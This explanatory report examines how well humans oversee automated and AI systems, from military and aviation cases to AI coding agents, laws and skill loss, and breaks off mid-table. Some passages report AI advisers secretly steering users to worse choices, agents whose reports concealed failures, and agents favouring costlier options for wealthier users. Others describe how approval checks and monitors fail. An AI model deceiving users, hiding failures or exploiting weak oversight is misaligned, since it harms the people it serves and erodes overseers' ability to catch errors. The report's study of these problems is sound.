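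Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of keeping to the automated settings.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the Washington Post that he had decided this after about five minutes. An American land-based missile would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have needed some of that time to decide how to respond.

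Petrov had little evidence independent of the satellites. Ground radar showed no missiles, but it couldn't have detected them so early in their flight. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. According to later explanations, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

A simple calculation supports Petrov's scepticism. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any night was one in a million, and the system gave a false warning on one night in a thousand. Only about one warning in a thousand would be real. The small number of missiles made a real attack even less likely. These figures are invented, and Petrov couldn't have known the true ones, but the example shows how his judgement could be sound without any special information about that night.

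Petrov could decide how to report the warning, but he had no authority to launch missiles. His superiors could have disagreed, so we don't know that a different report would have led to war. Much of the story also comes from what Petrov recalled many years later.

### Why famous cases can mislead

People remember the Überlingen collision because 71 people died, and they remember Petrov because he was right to dismiss a missile warning. If the attack had been real, the same decision on the same evidence would be an example of a disastrous override. These cases show how decisions can go wrong or right, but not how often. To compare following a warning with overruling it, investigators need a record of all the warnings, including those that operators handled without incident.

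It is also easy to choose cases that support one side. The Patriot shootings suggest that crews trust machines too much. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, attribute the USS Vincennes's mistaken 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner to a crew under extreme stress that rejected the ship's correct identification of the aircraft.

### Experiments with little time

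Time pressure tends to make people follow AI advice more closely. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants used AI estimates to assess tissue samples. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while their confidence hardly changed. Greater reliance could be a sensible way to save time if the AI is accurate, so this result alone doesn't show worse judgement.

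*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) provides clearer evidence that time pressure does harm. Participants under time pressure relied more on the AI, but they became worse at accepting its corrections (relative AI reliance) and at keeping their own right answers (relative self-reliance), and their overall accuracy fell. Putting participants' pay at risk made them spend 40% longer on their first answer, but it did not make them more accurate or better at judging the AI's advice.

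Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to the Patriot crew's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People who knew little about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after seeing an AI's recommendation. The rate rose to 25% among those with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

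The number of changes can't establish this, because switching to a right answer is an improvement. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. They switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time.

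### Military training and AI advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public group.

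Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets took part three years later, knew more about AI, and answered 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the other group. Their advantage remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, but only a randomised trial of the training could show that the training caused it.

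The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include rounds in which a participant's first answer already matched the advice, and keeping that answer isn't rejecting the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have excluded many rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed.

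Experiments with cadets and pictures of aircraft don't reproduce the conditions of a wartime targeting cell. The US military's Maven Smart System combines sensor data and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Citing Bloomberg, they add that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes, when it used to take hours or days.

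Those figures cover speed and staffing, but not how many recommendations were wrong or how many the commanders rejected. A faster system can leave less time to review each case. If 20 people had to review 1,000 proposed targets in a 12-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. If the software proposed 5,000, each would get less than three minutes.

Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to approve a strike, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the main issue was how much confidence in an identification commanders required. If so, commanders had determined much of the risk before an operator saw any individual case.

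By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training so that personnel understand a system's limits and are less prone to automation bias. A provisional text from a UN expert group on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, also calls for measures against automation bias. Neither passage specifies how much time an operator should have or what evidence they should check.

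### What a useful intervention requires

All oversight requires time and authority. In an emergency, an operator also needs evidence that does not come from the model and something reasonably safe to do while unsure. The cases differ most in what the operator could safely do.

| Operator | Time | Independent evidence | Authority | What they could do if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen dispatcher | Seconds to minutes | The caller's answers | Could ignore the alert | Send an ambulance |
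| Tupolev crew | 36 seconds after the instruction to climb | Sight of the other aircraft, which was unreliable at night | Final decision | Follow TCAS, if the rules had been clear |
| Patriot crew | About one minute | Very little without better communications | Could fire in self-defence | Wait, at the risk of a real missile hitting them |
| Petrov | About five minutes | None that could settle the question | Could classify and report the warning | Wait for ground radar |

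Organisations can help people find equipment faults before an emergency, while there is still time to deal with them. After the Tornado's loss, the British inquiry recommended work on how the aircraft's identification equipment could fail. The senior commander who reviewed the findings added that every aircraft should test the equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning should cover every type of failure.

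A fixed rule is better than discretion when operators would reject more right instructions than wrong ones. In the earlier notation, where *m* is the system's accuracy and operators follow a share *A* of its right instructions and correct a share *R* of its wrong ones, discretion improves on always following the system only if:

(1 − *m*) × *R* > *m* × (1 − *A*)

Suppose 99% of a system's instructions are right, and operators who may override it correct half of the wrong ones but reject 2% of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, they prevent 5 errors and cause about 20. The time they spend deliberating would make the result worse. Rules that require operators to follow the system are especially useful when several people must coordinate and the required action does little harm if the warning is false, as with a short climb or descent.

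A rule still needs exceptions for dangers that the system doesn't take into account. Pilots may disregard a collision-avoidance instruction that would endanger the aircraft, and the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves the pilot in command responsible for taking the action that will best avert a collision. The exception works because it is narrow. Doubting the system or preferring the controller's plan does not justify disregarding the instruction.

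The case for automatic compliance is much weaker when the system recommends firing a weapon. A mistaken shot can't be undone, and the number of correct classifications is a poor measure of the harm from the wrong ones. A better rule would require crews to get confirmation from a source that doesn't share the system's data before they fire. People could die if a real missile were approaching and confirmation came too late, so commanders would have to decide in advance which threats justify an exception and make sure crews have a second source to consult.

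## What changes when the adviser is a language model or an AI agent?

A risk score is a single number that an operator can compare with the case. A language model gives advice and writes an argument for it. An AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, may read files, run code and change records before it reports back.

A fluent argument can persuade people even when the advice is bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. In financial decisions, these advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of participants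 called them helpful.

Sabour and colleagues could measure the harm because they had designed one option to be the best. But people also ask language models which research method to use or which strategy to adopt, and such questions may have several defensible answers. Nobody can then calculate how often operators follow right advice or correct wrong advice. The usual measures still work when a question has a right answer. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as phishing. Bono, who works for Microsoft, reports that the agent improved the accuracy of the analysts' verdicts by 77%.

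An agent may also prepare the evidence that the operator uses to judge its work. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could check a wrong score against family records that the scoring tool had not written. Someone who reads only an agent's summary of its own analysis has no independent evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures. An operator has to check the original data or a log of what the agent did to catch these failures.

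### Experts and an agent with a hidden preference

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts defer to an agent when there is no single right answer (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026). Their 50 participants practised causal inference, which uses statistics to estimate the effect something had. The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions they faced.

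| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Adjusted levels of productivity | Changes over time, compared between groups |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Extend the programme | End it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Instructions hidden from participants required the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position.

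On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Some would have chosen that option anyway. If the agent's preference determined 72% of the decisions and the rest split evenly, agreement would be 72% + 14% = 86%, which matches the published effect of 72 percentage points. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

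The agent's preference had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 points (p = 0.069, which implies a 95% interval from about −1 to 35 points). However, the earlier choices strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four analytical preferences alone were enough to predict 82% of recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

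In an invented example, the cooperative's board wants a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and the programme raises yield per hectare by 6% and costs per hectare by 5%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1%. An analyst who measures productivity by yield per hectare would recommend extending the programme, while one who uses yield per unit of cost would recommend ending it. Neither has made a mistake, so a reviewer who looks only for errors would find nothing wrong.

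More than half the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An organisation therefore can't measure an agent's influence by reading such justifications. The participants who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence, since people normally justify a choice by giving their reasons, not where those reasons came from.

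Many participants may have had no opinion to give up. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Accepting a defensible suggestion in an unfamiliar field can be reasonable, and the agent had clear benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get more faulty analyses.

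The experiment used one task with synthetic data, and participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, so an agent without that instruction may be less one-sided.

Even without such instructions, an agent can strongly favor certain options. When the researchers gave the agent no side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A shared default like this pushes all analysts in the same direction, whereas random preferences would vary between them. If ten teams use the same agent and agree, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

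Some uninstructed preferences also work against the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 agents on choices of flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. When users made identical requests, eight of the agents systematically chose more expensive options for the wealthier users. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option.

### Judging a recommendation without a known answer

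Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to judge whether people should rely on a recommendation when nobody can check whether it is right. Its "epistemic warrant" is how widely it holds up when the question changes. For example, if the manager of a small clinic asks whether to buy booking system A or B and the model recommends A, the warrant is how widely the model would still recommend A if the question were changed. A "reliance certificate" estimates this with four tests.

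| Test | Example | Result if the model switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask it several times | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | List B before A | No warrant |
| Add a reasonable detail | Most patients are over 75 | Conditional warrant |
| Move to a broader or related situation | A dental practice needs a system | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tests has strong warrant. A separate language model writes the variations, so an organisation can automate the process.

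Conditional warrant may be the most useful result for an operator, because the detail that changes the answer shows which private information matters. If the model switches its recommendation from A to B for older patients, the manager should find out how old the clinic's patients are before buying A.

Vardi and Sedoc checked the certificate against 40 questions that experts had already sorted by warrant. For all six models, average certificate ratings rose or stayed level from each warrant category to the next higher one, and the trend was statistically significant for five models. On a separate set of 100 questions, people agreed more with one another when the model's recommendation had a stronger certificate. The certificate also added information beyond the model's stated confidence, which is often poorly calibrated.

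However, the tests measure a recommendation's stability, and a bad recommendation can be stable. A model that favoured expensive products in every situation could earn strong warrant for its recommendations. Human agreement is an imperfect check because people may share the model's bias. Vardi and Sedoc tested whether the certificate behaves as their theory predicts, not whether it helps operators make better decisions. For now, it gives better grounds for rejecting advice than for accepting it, since a recommendation that reverses when the options swap places deserves little weight, but a stable one still needs a good argument.

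### Approving an agent's actions one by one

When an AI agent can act, its operator may also have to approve each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical session had about four of these exchanges. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

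Users with more expertise had more to check. They received an average of 3,200 words per instruction in expert sessions, compared with about 600 in novice sessions. These figures depend on how a model classified the sessions.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026).

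Most of these requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also tested whether people would stop a dangerous one, as described in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, which would not run. Testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

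| | Automated check stopped the command | Automated check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the automated check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 requests. This fits approval fatigue, although people who got through that many requests may have worked less carefully from the start. The testers' own files were not at risk, so people might check more carefully in their own work. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands that each check stopped.

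Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Repeated approval requests also present each action without its context. A command to delete a folder is harmless if the folder holds temporary copies, but may be disastrous if it holds the only copy of a customer database. To judge that command when it is the fortieth request in a session, the operator has to remember the plan, what the agent has already changed and what depends on the folder.

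People appear to engage more with plans. Vonk reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan shows how the steps fit together and lets users comment on choices they are more likely to have an opinion about. But users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they are good at finding dangerous steps.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

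### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way developers design agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. An agent's user also loses track of what it is doing, and approving routine requests does little to help the user catch up.

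They add that poor oversight could influence the agents. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired users approve whatever comes with a fluent summary, training on their approvals could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over ones that help people find problems. The next users would then find it harder to check the agent's work, even though no developer intended this.

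Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the work around it. Developers could build software that asks users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, asks them what assumption an approval rests on, and groups related actions into one batch for review. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and plant errors to see whether staff catch them. Auditors could compare an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. The person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval.

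In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, while an agent's user has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise actions. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, as others expect, because explanations can also anchor people's judgement and no display prevents fatigue during a long shift. They add that nobody has yet demonstrated an agent reliable enough to make oversight unnecessary, as some expect well-aligned agents to be.

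The experiment with dangerous commands supports the paper's claim about fatigue. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, since it includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The effect on training is a plausible risk, but the paper does not measure it or test the proposed remedies. One of those remedies, recording an answer first, did not help doctors resist wrong advice in the heart-sound experiment.

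### Fewer and better-chosen checks

If constant approval requests exhaust people's attention, asking less often may be safer. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026), an opinion piece by a software company, argues for limits that someone sets in advance and the system enforces, with a record of what happens within them. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, recommends fewer requests, a short list of actions that always need a person's approval, and a second check by a different system. Neely still sees value in reading every output early in a deployment, when people are learning what the agent does.

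Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to act without approval within set limits, so they disagree with these writers less than it may seem. They would add that a person who handles only rare, difficult requests needs regular practice to stay competent.

Suppose an operator has 30 minutes to review an agent's requests. With 200 requests, each gets nine seconds, but with ten, each gets three minutes. The risk is that a dangerous action will be missing from the list. If the list covers a share *s* of dangerous actions and the operator stops a share *r* of those, selective approval stops more than the testers did when:

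*s* × *r* > 13.6%

A list that covered 60% of dangerous actions would meet this condition if the operator stopped at least 23% of them. An automated check would still have to cover the rest. Irreversible actions, such as deleting customer records or making payments, should take priority on the list over actions like overwriting a temporary file.

A list of dangerous actions would not include the choices in the farming experiment, because choosing how to measure productivity does not damage any files. Turner recommends standing instructions that require an agent to state such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first.

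Turner also wants to know how the conclusions would change under the alternatives, which an agent can work out quickly. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses. If 15 of them favour extending the programme, it matters little which one the agent chose. If only eight do, the board should see both sets of results and decide which measure of success it cares about.

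## What must organisations and laws provide for oversight to work?

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Where overrides were prohibited, better judgement by advisers would have made little difference. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes the case.

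### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, lending, education, public benefits and policing, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the duties of the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

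- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the law also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

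The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but an amending law postponed them in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need in order to comply. It also softens a general duty to train staff. Organisations must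 now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

### A different approach in the United States

American law on clinical software treats human review as a reason to regulate less. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

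The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance also excluded software for time-critical decisions, partly because of automation bias. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position on tools that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

The exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the tool's reasoning, which is easier to establish than whether doctors do review it. A tool could therefore qualify even if doctors seldom read the reasons it displays. The EU's rules are more demanding, since Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but effective oversight is also harder to prove.

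### Can a law prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It gives providers the duty to make operators aware of this bias, but deployers control many of the causes, such as workload and fatigue. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty. They also argue that adding a warning to the manual would not be enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

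Naming only one bias could also distort design. A provider worried about automation bias might add so many warnings that operators start rejecting good advice. The extra errors would then harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

Proving that automation bias caused a particular mistake would be difficult. Suppose a careful operator misses 30% of a system's errors. One miss wouldn't prove carelessness or bias. If an operator missed 14 out of 20 errors, carelessness or bias would be a much better explanation than bad luck, because a careful operator would do that badly less than once in 3,000 sets of 20. But if the system is 95% accurate, collecting 20 errors takes about 400 cases with known outcomes.

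Sometimes there is no agreed right answer against which to judge an overseer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which the provider of a hiring tool considers it fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer who accepts this shortlist breaches the provider's standard, but the decision may not be wrong, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

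Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the work, including when operators made their decisions. A log showing 40 approvals in four minutes would be better evidence than the outcome of any one case. They also want technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does.

An organisation that meets the AI Act's requirements may still be making decisions that count as automated under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts such decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how far a lender's decision depended on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a person had full authority to make a different one.

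### Assumptions that often fail

EDPS collects cases in which organisations or the public expected too much of human oversight.

| Assumption | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have authority | England's exam grades, 2020 | An algorithm lowered about 40% of grades from teachers' predictions, and the external advisory group had no power to change how it worked |
| Reviewers want to find errors | Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, 2016–2019 | Targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices, and many issued them without proper review |
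| Operators are ready to take over | Uber's self-driving test car, 2018 | The safety driver was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Experts will catch a weak system's mistakes | IBM's Watson for Oncology | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge unsafe recommendations |

These failures need different remedies, though they are well-known cases and so can't show how often oversight fails. Training might have helped the cancer doctors, but not an advisory group without power. Careful checking would not have been enough at Robodebt, because the scheme calculated many debts by an unlawful method, averaging a person's annual income over the year. A reviewer who followed that method correctly would still have approved debts that people didn't owe.

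### Do overseers correct a discriminatory AI?

Lawmakers also hope that human oversight will prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's research centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay money to a lender. They then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

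Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair, as if hiring or lending. 460 professionals worked without AI, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

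Participants were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones. Neither type influenced individual choices much. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this was enough to change the overall pattern. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with a generic model, participants discriminated against women. The fair models did not reduce nationality bias.

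The generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the researchers' data (about 91% to 92%, compared with 85%), so participants had a financial reason to follow the generic models. Many employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

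A manager reviewing these decisions one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong, since either applicant in a pair might be a reasonable choice. The discrimination was visible only across thousands of decisions, so an organisation has to look for it in the combined results.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. None required an agency to test beforehand whether people could oversee its algorithm. Green argues that most research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. A promise of human oversight then makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt, and when the system causes harm, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the leaders who chose it.

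One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the software companies blamed the people who used it. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A lead that is right 4% of the time might be worth following, but it is too unreliable to justify an arrest. The detectives should have looked for other evidence, and their superiors should have foreseen what could happen if they didn't.

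Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision, then test whether people can oversee it, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. After adoption, the agency would monitor how staff used the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

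Green's general verdict on human oversight is too pessimistic for some settings. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, and clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors when software checked their work. But Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on oversight. Later monitoring matters too, because volunteers in a trial don't face a real backlog or a hostile manager.

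Human review can also serve purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain facts that the system missed, hear the reasons for the decision and challenge it in court. EDPS lists the right to go to court among principles proposed by Laux, which assume that overseers may themselves be biased or mistaken. An official who hears an appeal can also learn private information directly from the person affected, which an official approving cases in bulk usually can't.

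This is a strong argument for appeals, but a weaker one for requiring a signature on every decision. Appeals help only the people who make them, and someone who receives a wrong debt notice may simply pay it, so an agency still needs to test its system. A right of appeal also doesn't resolve Green's point about blame, because an official can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had the time and freedom to make a different one.

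### Do people lose the skill to take over?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned about lost practice and noted that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate. Her examples came mainly from industrial control rooms. An operator who seldom controls a plant by hand becomes slower and less steady at it, and loses hands-on knowledge of how the plant behaves. Taking over usually requires more skill than normal work, because something unusual has gone wrong.

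Bainbridge warned that early automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She suggested letting operators control the plant manually for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type fell from 28.4% (226 of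 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 2 to 10 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors might have found fewer growths because they were tired or hurried. In the second period, doctors using AI found growths in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate. Since this kind of AI usually helps doctors find more, the patients or working conditions may also have changed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

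Research on pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their ability to fly by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. If this applies elsewhere, staff should practise working out what is happening as well as operating the controls.

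The evidence does not establish how quickly professionals lose skills when they use AI, or whether they regain them. But it is good enough to justify measuring how well staff perform unaided, especially where they would have to manage without the system if it failed. The colonoscopy study also does not address people who train with AI from the beginning and may never acquire the skill, which was Bainbridge's greater worry.

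### A workable programme

An organisation can start by calculating how much time oversight takes. If a proper review takes six minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for five hours a day, each reviewer can handle at most 50 cases a day. An office with 200 cases a day then needs four reviewers, or a way to choose which cases to review. Reviewers also need the power to refuse a recommendation without asking the manager whose targets depend on accepting it.

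Operators must be able to override the system without fear of punishment. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that organisations tend to penalise the person who overrides the system. Judging overrides by their outcomes alone would have this effect. In the earlier example, a doctor was right to treat a patient with a 17% risk of a serious condition, because missing the condition was nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Yet 83 of every 100 such patients turn out not to have it. A hospital that reprimanded doctors for each needless treatment would discourage a policy that prevents 153 units of harm for every 83 it causes. An override is justified if it was reasonable given what the operator knew at the time.

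The organisation needs a record of the recommendation, the decision and the main reason for any override, written before the outcome is known, so it can judge the decision later. The record should be short, because tired operators will accept a recommendation if accepting takes one click and overriding takes a two-page form. Asking operators for their reasons in a random sample of acceptances would make the burden more even and show whether they can explain why they agreed.

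The organisation can then compare the overrides with the outcomes. Suppose a hospital scores 200 overrides of yes-or-no recommendations, and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no.

| Reason recorded | Overrides | Corrected an error | Created an error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact missing from the model's inputs | 60 | 45 | 15 | +30 |
| A wrong input | 40 | 36 | 4 | +32 |
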